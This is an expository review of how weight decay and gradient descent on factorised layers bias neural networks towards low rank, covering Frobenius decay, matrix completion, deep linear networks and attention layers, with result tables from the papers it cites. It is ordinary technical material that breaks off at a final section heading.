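The effect on the solution is easiest to see in a two-layer network with no activation function, whose output for an input x is Wx, where W = ABᵀ. Let the columns of X be the training inputs and those of Y the correct outputs, and assume that the inputs are whitened (XXᵀ is the identity matrix). The loss ½‖Y − WX‖² then equals ½‖W − YXᵀ‖² plus a constant, so training approximates YXᵀ. If A and B have enough columns, weight decay on them soft-thresholds the singular values of YXᵀ, as in matrix denoising, whereas weight decay on a single matrix W multiplies them all by 1/(1 + λ).

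The table compares the two for λ = 0.4 and a target with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| | Target | Weight decay on A and B | Weight decay on a single W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71 |
| Rank | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Effective rank | 4.44 | 2.75 | 4.44 |
| Squared distance from target | 0 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

At the same λ, the factorised network loses two directions and fits the target much less closely. It would predict better only if those two directions, and part of the other three, were noise.

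Weight decay multiplies each factor by slightly less than one at every step, so on its own it shrinks the product proportionally. The fixed subtraction arises because the gradient step also depends on the size of the factors. Take one direction with target value s and balanced factors, so that a = b and the current singular value is σ = a². The gradient moves a at the rate a(s − σ) and weight decay moves it at the rate −λa, so

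dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ − λ).

Weight decay shrinks a small singular value σ slowly, but training also changes it slowly, because both rates are scaled by σ. The balance between the two therefore does not depend on σ in the way it would for a single matrix. If s is greater than λ, σ settles at s − λ, and otherwise it shrinks to zero.

### Penalising the product

Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, tried to make factorised networks train as much like ordinary ones as possible. They replaced weight decay on the factors with Frobenius decay, the penalty (λ/2)‖ABᵀ‖². In the one-direction example, this changes the rate to 2σ(s − σ − λσ), so σ settles at s/(1 + λ), as it would for a single unfactorised matrix.

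They tested the change mainly on ResNets, image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The number in a name such as ResNet56 is the number of layers. These layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across an image. Khodak and colleagues rearranged each layer's filters into a matrix and factorised it, except in the first and last layers. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes.

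One group of experiments used factors large enough to represent any W, so neither the factorisation nor its penalty set a fixed limit on the final network's rank. Multiplying the factors together after training gave a network of the original size. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. "Factor decay" is weight decay on the separate factors.

| Data and network | Not factorised | Two factors, factor decay | Two factors, Frobenius decay | Three factors, factor decay | Three factors, Frobenius decay |
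|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 92.66 | 92.11 | 93.32 | 91.37 | 93.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56 | 93.15 | 92.95 | 94.13 | 92.52 | 93.89 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 93.61 | 93.73 | 94.28 | 93.25 | 94.42 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet32 | 68.17 | 68.84 | 70.32 | 67.84 | 70.25 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | 70.25 | 70.60 | 72.79 | 69.62 | 72.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 72.11 | 72.33 | 73.98 | 71.28 | 74.17 |

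Frobenius decay gave higher accuracy than factor decay in every row and in six further comparisons with two much wider factors. For ResNet56 with two factors, it led by 1.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.19 on CIFAR-100, much more than the spread between runs. With Frobenius decay, ResNet56 beat an unfactorised ResNet110, which has about twice as many weights after training.

Khodak and colleagues concluded that factorising without Frobenius decay is worse than ordinary training. Their CIFAR-10 results support this, but their CIFAR-100 results don't. Compared with unfactorised networks, factor decay lowered accuracy in eight of nine cases on CIFAR-10 but raised it in five of nine on CIFAR-100, by up to about one point. Factor decay lost most of the benefit of the extra weights.

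Frobenius decay is weight decay on W, so a factorised network trained with it minimises the same penalised loss as the unfactorised network. With factors this large, the two networks can also represent the same functions. Frobenius decay still beats unfactorised training by about one point for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10. This gain must come from the path gradient descent takes when it updates A and B instead of W, so it is not evidence for a better penalty. The comparison between Frobenius decay and factor decay does isolate the penalty, because the rest of the training was the same.

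The results with three factors fit the idea that a stronger bias towards low rank does more harm. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that weight decay on L balanced factors penalises the sum of σ^(2/L), so three factors give a penalty on σ^(2/3), which penalises small singular values more heavily than the nuclear norm does. Under factor decay, three factors scored 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than two in every row. Under Frobenius decay, three factors scored sometimes higher and sometimes lower than two, by at most about half a point, so the extra factor was not harmful in itself.

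### Networks with few weights

Khodak and colleagues also trained networks whose factors were too small to represent every W. For these they often used spectral initialisation, which draws starting weights for an ordinary layer and sets A and B to their closest low-rank factorisation. They tested a WideResNet, a ResNet with many more filters per layer, on CIFAR-10. The full network has about 36.5 million weights and an error of 3.21 per cent. The next table shows the errors, in per cent, of versions that have 6.7 and 1.7 per cent of the weights and were trained from ordinary starting values. It includes Tensor-Train, a factorisation that replaces each layer's weights with a chain of small multi-dimensional tables.

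| Penalty | Low-rank, 6.7% of weights | Low-rank, 1.7% | Tensor-Train, 6.7% | Tensor-Train, 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor decay, λ = 0.005 | 5.31 | 7.62 | 7.33 | 8.55 |
| Factor decay, weaker λ | 5.86 | 8.63 | 5.20 | 7.01 |
| Frobenius decay | 3.89 | 7.23 | 5.02 | 7.26 |

At 6.7 per cent of the original weights, compression added about a third as much error under Frobenius decay as under factor decay. At 1.7 per cent, the advantage of Frobenius decay was small compared with the spread between runs.

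The row with a weaker λ tests an argument that smaller networks need less regularisation because they have less capacity to overfit. This test multiplies λ by the share of weights that remain after compression, which reduces it from 0.005 to about 0.0003 in the larger of the two compressed networks. The weaker λ helped Tensor-Train about as much as Frobenius decay did, so the original penalty on its factors was probably too strong. In the low-rank networks, the weaker λ raised the error.

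The advantage of Frobenius decay also depends on the starting weights. The table below shows this with test accuracies (%) for a different network, a ResNet32 with twice the usual number of filters. Before compression, this network scored 94.49% on CIFAR-10 and 75.41% on CIFAR-100.

| Data and share of weights kept | Ordinary start, factor decay | Ordinary start, Frobenius decay | Spectral start, factor decay | Spectral start, Frobenius decay |
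|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 93.59 | 92.92 | 92.52 | 94.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 87.95 | 83.05 | 87.36 | 87.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 72.71 | 71.85 | 71.71 | 74.41 |
| CIFAR-100, 2% | 61.08 | 55.31 | 60.79 | 61.40 |

Frobenius decay lowered accuracy in all four rows with an ordinary start, by nearly five points or more at the highest compression, but raised it with a spectral start. Using both changes together gave the best accuracy throughout, though at two per cent of the weights it barely beat the ordinary method. *Factorized layers revisited*, Microsoft's account of the work for a wider audience, also stresses that each change lowered accuracy when used alone. In VGG19, an older design without the ResNet's added connections, Frobenius decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.71 to 91.57 per cent at ten per cent of the weights, even with an ordinary start.

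### Translation and BERT

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain factorised layers by default. Their attention layers, which let each word draw on information from other words, multiply pairs of weight matrices together. Khodak and colleagues applied Frobenius decay to these products in a translation model trained on the IWSLT-14 dataset. Ordinary weight decay had little effect on translation quality or lowered it, while a tuned amount of Frobenius decay raised it. This benefit disappeared when they compressed the model, and spectral initialisation mattered much more.

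They also trained BERT, a 110-million-weight language model from 2018, and fine-tuned it to answer questions about short passages. With ordinary weight decay, its F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, was 88.55. Adding the Frobenius penalty to the loss lowered the score to 88.16, but applying Frobenius decay as a separate step, as AdamW does with weight decay, gave 88.88. When they halved the size of the attention factors, the separate step raised the score from 87.35 to 87.69. Gains of a third of a point, with one score reported for each setting, are much weaker evidence than the ResNet results.

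### Did the nuclear norm do the harm?

Khodak and colleagues confirmed that factor decay acts as a nuclear-norm penalty in practice. In a factorised ResNet20, the weight-decay term stayed close to the nuclear norm for most of training, at every rank they tried. Factor decay may have done worse because it removed useful directions from the weight matrices, but this result doesn't establish that. The paper also notes that standard theory favours a low rank, since known upper bounds on the generalisation gap of simple factorised networks grow with the square root of the rank.

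Several of their results count against the nuclear norm as the whole explanation. Weakening factor decay in the low-rank WideResNet weakens the nuclear-norm penalty, yet the error rose from 5.31 to 5.86 per cent. They also varied the strength of factor decay in ResNets and found no setting that matched Frobenius decay. In the ResNet20 runs that Microsoft plots, the nuclear norm was lower under Frobenius decay, the better penalty, than under factor decay. This does not show which network had the lower rank, because a nuclear norm can fall when all the singular values shrink together.

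Khodak and colleagues proposed that Frobenius decay works by keeping the effective learning rate high. The layers come before normalisation layers, so only the direction of W affects the output. That direction changes at a rate of roughly η/‖W‖², where η is the step size, so a penalty that keeps ‖W‖ small keeps the rate high. To test this, they trained a low-rank ResNet20 without decay, but after each step they rescaled its normalised layers to match the Frobenius norms of a run with Frobenius decay. The two runs had almost the same training loss and test accuracy throughout. Frobenius decay also kept the effective learning rate higher than factor decay did.

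The rescaling experiment is good evidence about Frobenius decay, because rescaling a layer that precedes normalisation changes neither its output nor its rank, but it is less informative about factor decay. A factor-decay run with its layers rescaled to the norms of the Frobenius-decay run would separate the two explanations. If its accuracy matched that of the Frobenius-decay run, the speed of learning would explain the gap. Otherwise, the change in the relative sizes of the singular values would be the more likely cause.

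Kamalakara, Locatelli and colleagues (*Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks*, 2022) independently repeated the comparison and disputed the explanation. They reasoned that if a higher effective learning rate improves accuracy, halving η should reduce it. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet (about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes), and a version of the language model GPT-2 on LM1B, a standard collection of sentences. The first two rows give accuracy in per cent. The last gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

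| Task and rank, as a share of full rank | Factor decay, η | Factor decay, η/2 | Frobenius decay, η | Frobenius decay, η/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 72.59 | 73.12 | 79.79 | 79.84 |
| ImageNet, 50% | 74.83 | 75.04 | 76.13 | 75.97 |
| LM1B, 62% | 39.01 | 38.87 | 39.20 | 38.78 |

Frobenius decay had an advantage of seven points on CIFAR-100 and about one point on ImageNet, but no clear advantage on text. Halving η made little difference, though it helped slightly under factor decay.

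Kamalakara and colleagues point to rank instead. They measure it as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, which, like the entropy-based effective rank, does not depend on the overall scale of the matrix. Under factor decay, the large singular values grew at the expense of the small ones. On CIFAR-100 the measure was 16.4 with factor decay and 39.87 with Frobenius decay. The difference was smaller on ImageNet (58.00 against 68.72) and negligible on text (205.70 against 206.93). The accuracy gap was also largest on CIFAR-100.

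Results on three tasks cannot show that the loss of rank caused the loss of accuracy, since another factor could have produced both. Halving the step size η also does not necessarily halve the effective learning rate, because smaller steps make the weights of a normalised layer grow more slowly, which raises η/‖W‖². Still, on CIFAR-100, Frobenius decay at half the step size beat factor decay at the full step size by more than seven points. Anyone who attributes this gap only to the speed of learning would also have to explain why halving the step size under either penalty changed almost nothing.

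The two accounts are also compatible. Factor decay can lower a layer's rank and slow its learning at the same time, and a network that has already lost most of its weights to compression has few directions it does not need. The accuracies alone are not enough to tell whether factor decay increased the bias or left more variance in place.

### Later uses of the idea

Researchers have since used Frobenius decay in other methods, mostly without repeating the comparison with factor decay. In *Cuttlefish*, Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) compared the full recipe, including spectral initialisation, with their own method of training low-rank networks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the recipe reached 94.38 per cent accuracy with less than a fifth of the weights, against 94.41 for the full network. A VGG-19 with a tenth of the weights reached 92.23, against 93.41 for the full network.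 Wang and colleagues attributed the VGG-19 result to factorising the early layers. In their own method they kept some of these layers at full rank, and they added Frobenius decay only where it raised accuracy.

Two papers apply decay to the product when fine-tuning with LoRA. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) points out that multiplying each factor by 1 − ηλ multiplies the product by (1 − ηλ)², which shrinks it about twice as much per step as an ordinary layer. It therefore uses split weight decay, which multiplies each factor by √(1 − ηλ) so that the product is multiplied by 1 − ηλ, and it names Frobenius decay as the closest earlier idea. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) adopts the same rule.

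Split weight decay, however, differs from Frobenius decay. Under plain gradient descent, the one-direction equation becomes dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ − λ/2), so the rule halves the strength of the nuclear-norm penalty and leaves its form unchanged. Both papers use it with variants of Muon, an optimiser that makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. The rate at which a singular value changes then no longer scales with its size, so the result for plain gradient descent does not apply.

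Newer experiments have also found that factor decay lowers rank. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay lowers the rank of attention products. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) found that stronger decay lowers the ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm in both LoRA and attention layers. This ratio falls as fewer singular values dominate.

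The same paper also reports results from switching weight decay off partway through training. In a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data, switching it off after 150 could raise validation accuracy by more than one percentage point over constant decay that reached a similar ratio. This may be because soft-thresholding also shrinks the strong directions, which can recover once the penalty is gone.

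## Matrix completion by gradient descent: low rank without small norms

Weight decay on a factorised layer penalises the nuclear norm, but a factorised model can end up with low rank even when λ is zero. The clearest case is matrix completion, where the observed entries are the training set and the hidden entries are the test set. The model is W = ABᵀ, where A and B are square matrices the same size as W, so W can have any rank. Gradient descent starts from small random values of A and B and minimises the squared error on the observed entries, with no penalty.

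Infinitely many matrices fit the observed entries, so the result depends on the path training takes. Gradient descent on W never changes the hidden entries, because they do not affect the loss, so if W starts at zero, they stay at zero. Gradient descent on A and B does change hidden entries, because each row of A affects a whole row of W. Researchers call a preference implicit regularisation when it comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty.

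### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that this procedure finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps are small enough and the starting weights are close enough to zero. They stated the conjecture for matrices X = UUᵀ, which have no negative eigenvalues, and for observations that are weighted sums of the entries of X.

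"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" proved that gradient flow approaches the fit with the smallest nuclear norm as its starting values go to zero, for observations whose weight matrices commute. Matrices commute when the order of multiplying any two of them does not matter. Such matrices share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so the problem reduces to finding a list of non-negative numbers. For example, suppose X is diagonal with entries x₁ and x₂, and the only observation is 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. The fits (1, 0) and (0, 2) have nuclear norms of 1 and 2. If both entries start at α, gradient flow multiplies x₁ by e^(4s) and x₂ by e^(2s), where s grows during training, so x₂ always equals √(αx₁). With α = 0.0001, training ends near x₁ = 0.995 and x₂ = 0.01. As α goes to zero, the result approaches (1, 0), the fit with the smaller norm.

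Observations of single entries mostly do not commute, so the evidence for the conjecture in matrix completion was experimental. Gunasekar and colleagues tested a grid of 3 × 3 problems with four observed entries, and most runs from small starting weights ended very close to the minimum nuclear norm. In some larger simulations, the final nuclear norm was visibly above the minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues thought the starting weights might not have been small enough, or the conjecture might need weakening.

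A gap also appeared on MovieLens, a dataset of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The table compares three matrices that fit the training ratings almost exactly. The test set was ten ratings from each person.

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.2880 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.2631 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

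Gradient descent on the factors found a matrix whose nuclear norm was six per cent above the minimum, but its test error was nine per cent lower than that of the minimum-norm matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues included the test errors only to show that the bias was useful. But if a small nuclear norm were the only reason for the good predictions, the minimum-norm matrix should have predicted at least as well.

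### Experiments with few observed entries

When there are enough observations, the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so an experiment cannot show whether gradient descent favours small nuclear norm or low rank. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) therefore reduced the number of observed entries until the two solutions differed. They used random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, and factorised W into two, three or four full-size matrices.

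Every method recovered the true matrix when many entries were observed. With few observed entries, gradient descent on the factors gave a matrix with lower effective rank, higher nuclear norm and lower error on the hidden entries than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. Three and four factors did much better than two. Smaller starting weights moved the two-factor results further towards low rank, so overly large starting weights could not explain why gradient descent missed the minimum-nuclear-norm solution.

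The true matrices in these experiments had low rank, the case where a preference for low rank should help. Later theory supports that part of the result. *Global Convergence Analysis of Vanilla Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Matrix Completion* (2025) proves that gradient descent without a penalty converges in low-rank completion, though the proof assumes a spectral initialisation rather than small random weights.

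### A matrix whose norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen proved in 2020 that in some completion problems gradient descent drives every norm towards infinity. One example is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (w, 1) and (1, 0), where only w is hidden. Its singular values always multiply to 1, and its nuclear norm is √(w² + 4).

| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
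| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1, 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.01 | 100.02 | 100.01 | 1.001 |

A preference for small norms selects w = 0, whereas a preference for low effective rank pushes w away from zero without limit, because the effective rank keeps falling towards 1 as |w| grows. The ordinary rank is 2 for every w.

The initial sign of the determinant can force training towards the second outcome. The current product ABᵀ has rows (w, x) and (y, z), and training pushes x and y towards 1 and z towards 0. If the factors start balanced, with AᵀA = BᵀB, and the determinant wz − xy starts positive, then the logarithm of the determinant changes at a finite rate under gradient flow. The determinant therefore cannot reach zero in finite time, so wz stays greater than xy. If the training error goes to zero, xy approaches 1 while z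 approaches 0, so w must grow without limit.

Initialising A and B to the same small multiple of the identity matrix meets both conditions. With small random weights, the factors are roughly balanced, but the determinant is positive only about half the time. If the determinant starts negative, the argument does not imply that w must grow.

The growth is slow. When training starts from the identity and the loss is half the sum of squared errors, w is close to the cube root of 6t for large training time t. Reaching w = 10 takes a time of about 170, and reaching w = 100 takes about 170,000. Any real run stops at a finite w, but longer training gives a larger norm.

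The example refutes the broad idea that gradient descent always leads to a small norm of some kind. It does not strictly contradict the 2017 conjecture, which assumed that the weights settle at an exact fit, because here they never do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep-learning theory, calls the general nuclear-norm conjecture false, because gradient flow sometimes finds a solution of lower rank than the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

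Whether low rank is the better preference depends on the true value of the hidden entry. If that value is 0, preferring low rank gives a squared test error of w², which grows throughout training while the training error falls.

### How the number of factors changes the speed of growth

Arora and colleagues explained the preference for low rank by the rates at which singular values grow. For N balanced factors, the growth rate of a singular value σ is proportional to Nσ^(2 − 2/N). With a single matrix, this factor is 1 whatever the size of σ. With two or more, a singular value grows slowly while it is small and speeds up as it gets larger, and the difference between small and large values widens as N increases.

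In this example, two directions have target values 1 and 0.5, and both start at 0.001. The next table gives the size of the weaker one when the stronger one reaches 0.5, half its target.

| Factors | Growth rate for target s | Size of the weaker direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s − σ | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2σ(s − σ) | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3σ^(4/3)(s − σ) | 0.006 |

In this example the weaker direction eventually reaches its target, because the data determine what that target is. In matrix completion, a few strong directions may fit all the observed entries before the others have grown. The gradient is then zero and training stops, leaving many tiny singular values and a few large ones, whose size this process does not limit.

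### What depth adds to weight decay

With weight decay, depth also changes the penalty. Weight decay on L balanced matrices penalises the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of their product, as in the image networks with three factors per layer. The exponent is 2/L because L numbers whose product is σ have the smallest sum of squares when each equals σ^(1/L), and that sum is Lσ^(2/L). As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero σ, so the penalised sum approaches the rank.

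The table compares a matrix of rank 1 with a smaller matrix of rank 2, leaving out the constant in front of the sum.

| Factors | Penalty on each singular value | Singular values 3 and 0 | Singular values 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | σ | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | σ^(2/3) | 2.08 | 2 |
| 4 | σ^(1/2) | 1.73 | 2 |
| 10 | σ^(1/5) | 1.25 | 2 |

With up to three factors, weight decay favours the matrix with smaller singular values, and with four or more it favours the one with lower rank.

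Training without weight decay does not necessarily minimise this penalty. In the 2 × 2 example, the singular values multiply to 1, so the sum of σ^(2/L) is smallest at w = 0 for every L, but unpenalised training can drive w to infinity. For commuting observations, Arora and colleagues proved that if gradient flow on any number of factors converges to an exact fit, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm, even in problems where it does not minimise the sum of σ^(2/L).

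Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, proved that minimising the norm of the weights also biases residual networks such as ResNets towards low rank. This bias depends on the norms of the network's input and output matrices. The residual blocks alone would not produce it, because they pass their input on unchanged when all their weights are zero, so they can represent the identity function, which has full rank, with zero norm.

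The proof gives an exact formula for linear networks. With two matrices per block, infinitely many blocks and equal weight decay everywhere, the penalty on a singular value σ is σ if σ is at most 1, and 1 + ln σ if it is larger. The matrix with singular values 3 and 0 then has a total penalty of 2.10, against 2 for the one with 1 and 1. If the decay on the blocks is a hundredth of that on the input and output matrices, the totals are 0.067 and 0.112, so the rank-1 matrix has the smaller penalty. Very weak decay on the blocks makes the penalty nearly proportional to rank, and strong decay makes it the nuclear norm.

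Nonlinear functions need another definition of rank. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest number of intermediate values through which one can compute it. The paper proves that, for very deep networks without residual connections, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by the depth, lies between the largest rank of the function's local linear approximations and its bottleneck rank. Boix-Adsera derived similar limits for nonlinear residual networks with weak weight decay on the blocks, but noted that training may not find the weights that minimise the penalty.

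### Deep networks that fail to fit

If depth strengthens the preference for low rank, very deep networks should have trouble fitting high-rank targets. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different depths on 128 examples from linear functions of rank 1 to 64. The networks used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and had no weight decay. Shallow networks reached zero training loss, but deeper ones did not, and their loss rose with depth and with the rank of the target.

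Huh and colleagues attribute this to a preference for low rank, which would make it underfitting. They tried ten learning rates for each depth and several scales of starting weights, but could not rule out poor optimisation. They also found that high-rank targets needed much finer tuning, as we would expect if optimisation were part of the problem.

A related experiment on linear networks is easier to interpret, because extra layers do not change which functions a linear network can represent. Test error rose with depth when the target had rank 30 and fell when it had rank 4. At ranks 4 and 16, networks of every depth fitted the training data exactly, so underfitting cannot explain the differences in test error at those ranks.

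They then replaced each layer of a small image classifier with a product of several matrices, again without changing what the network could represent. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Change to the classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Penalty on effective rank | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| Penalty on nuclear norm | 87.0 | 58.1 |
| Two factors per layer | 89.1 | 61.2 |
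| Four factors per layer | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Eight factors per layer | 88.0 | 61.5 |

Four factors raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.5 points, and eight raised it by less. On ImageNet, using two factors per layer added 1.8 points to an 8-layer network, 0.9 to a 10-layer one and 0.4 to an 18-layer one. Networks with 34 or more layers did not improve. Huh and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that a moderate preference for low rank helps on natural images and that too strong a preference hurts.

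In the table, directly penalising effective rank or the nuclear norm improved accuracy by about one point at most, which is a reason to doubt that rank explains all of the gain. Factorising a layer also changes the speed of training, and Huh and colleagues suggest that the gains come from both the network's structure and gradient descent. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because they reported the best test accuracy reached during training.

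### Proofs of low rank in nonlinear networks

The best-established results for ordinary nonlinear networks concern weight decay. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument that needs no assumption about the data. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single example has rank at most 1, so a batch of B examples adds a matrix of rank at most B to the weights. Weight decay also multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ at each step, where μ is the step size and λ is the weight decay coefficient. After enough steps, the older weights have almost vanished, so the weight matrix is close to a sum of recent low-rank updates.

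If the norm of the weights settles down, the matrix divided by its norm ends up within a distance ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

B ln(2/ε)/(2μλ).

This limit does not depend on the layer's width, but it can be far higher than the rank of any layer in an ordinary image classifier. With B = 128, μ = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, it is about 3.8 million. The formula is more useful for predicting that smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues confirmed all three effects in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) also found that the strength of weight decay was a good predictor of the final rank in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

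Other theorems use the structure of classification problems. Late in training, a network's internal representations of the training examples in a class are often nearly identical, which researchers call neural collapse. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) proves that, with weight decay, the approximate rank of the weight matrices falls as the variation within classes falls. When weight decay is small and some further constraints hold, the weights that minimise the penalised loss have low rank.

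None of this proves that the network predicts well, since a network whose weights are all zero has the lowest possible rank. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves that weight decay brings the weight matrix of a two-layer network close to rank two, and that this tightens an upper bound on the generalisation error. The error itself may not change when the bound tightens, and the bound does not show that the network fits the training data. Galanti and colleagues compared rank with test accuracy in their experiments and found that the bias towards low rank had only a marginal effect on generalisation.

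## Attention layers in language models

The attention layers in transformers are factorised, and developers usually train these models with weight decay. GPT-3, LLaMA 2 and the original vision transformer all used a decay of 0.1. If weight decay favours low rank in these layers, it does so in widely used models, whether or not their developers intended it.

### Two matrix products in each head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer updates each vector using information from the others. The layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K turn a token's vector x into two shorter vectors, and the score that links token i to token j is

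(Kxᵢ)ᵀ(Qxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(KᵀQ)xⱼ.

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The value matrix V produces another short vector for each token. The head takes the weighted average of these vectors, and the output matrix O maps the average back to full length. Multiplying by O before or after averaging gives the same result, so the head's output depends on V and O only through their product OV.

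Each attention head contains two factorised layers, KᵀQ and OV, and weight decay on balanced factors penalises the nuclear norm of each product. Some models, including LLaMA 2, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Their attention scores do not depend on KᵀQ alone, so the argument is only approximate for that product. The argument does not apply to the transformer's feed-forward layers, because they have an activation function between their two matrices.

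The length of the query vectors limits the rank of KᵀQ even without weight decay. In a model with token vectors of length 756 and query vectors of length 64, KᵀQ is a 756 × 756 matrix of rank at most 64. Weight decay can only lower the rank further.

### Rank in small transformers

Kobayashi and colleagues measured a matrix's rank as the smallest fraction of its singular values that together make up at least 95 per cent of their sum. For example, if the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.2, the largest two make up 93 per cent of the sum and the largest three make up 99 per cent, so the measure is 3/4. Rescaling the matrix does not change this measure.

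They first trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on associative recall. The input is a list of 20 pairs of symbols followed by one symbol from the list, and the model has to produce that symbol's partner. They replaced five per cent of the correct answers with random ones and varied the weight decay on the attention layers. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both products and balanced the factors sooner, and the weight-decay term approached the nuclear norm. Stronger decay also lowered the ranks in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 24 hours. In both experiments they reported ranks but not accuracy, so these results support the mechanism but don't show whether it improves predictions.

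The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but these models used AdamW. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that, if AdamW converges and the weights stay small, it ends near a stationary point of a loss with a squared penalty of strength ελ, where λ is the weight decay strength and ε is a tiny constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero. Their language models used ε = 10⁻⁸, so λ = 0.1 would correspond to a penalty of only 10⁻⁹. Large language models are not trained to such a point, so the evidence that AdamW lowers rank in practice comes from experiments.

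### Separate decay for attention and feed-forward layers

The same team trained language models with 125 million weights on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and set the decay separately for attention and feed-forward layers. The table shows test perplexity, averaged over three or five runs (the paper gives both numbers), with standard errors of up to 0.05.

| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
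|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.01 | 11.94 | 11.95 | 11.94 | 11.89 | 11.97 |
| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.90 | 11.90 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity in every row. Raising it to 0.25 increased perplexity by 0.03 to 0.12, and removing it did so by 0.05 to 0.11. Some of these differences are within the noise, but the pattern is the same in all five rows. According to the abstract, low rank in attention "can damage" performance. In the table, perplexity was slightly lower with moderate pressure towards low rank, and about the same with the strongest pressure as with none.

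Weight decay on the feed-forward layers had a larger effect than decay on the attention layers. With attention decay at 0.1, raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52. The best value may be higher still, since 0.25 was the largest value tested. Feed-forward decay is not a nuclear-norm penalty on a product, so most of the benefit of weight decay in these models probably comes from something other than low-rank regularisation. The models also trained on fresh text throughout, which leaves little overfitting for a penalty to prevent.

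Even within the attention layers, the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank. Changing the decay also changes the effective learning rate and the size of KᵀQ. A smaller KᵀQ gives smaller attention scores, so softmax spreads attention more evenly over the tokens. Frobenius decay on the matrix products, which Khodak and colleagues tried on BERT, would be a useful control because it shrinks the products without specifically favouring low rank.

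Later work also supports giving attention layers less decay than feed-forward layers. *AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the decay of each weight matrix every 500 steps, giving less decay to matrices more strongly dominated by a few large singular values. The query and key matrices were usually the most dominated, so they received the least decay. In LLaMA-type models with 60 million to one billion weights, this method gave lower validation perplexity than uniform decay in all 12 comparisons. With the best base setting for each method, the one-billion-weight model reached a perplexity of 14.55, against 14.66 with uniform decay. The method also changes the total amount of decay, so the gain may not come only from how the decay is distributed.

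### Do large models have low-rank attention?

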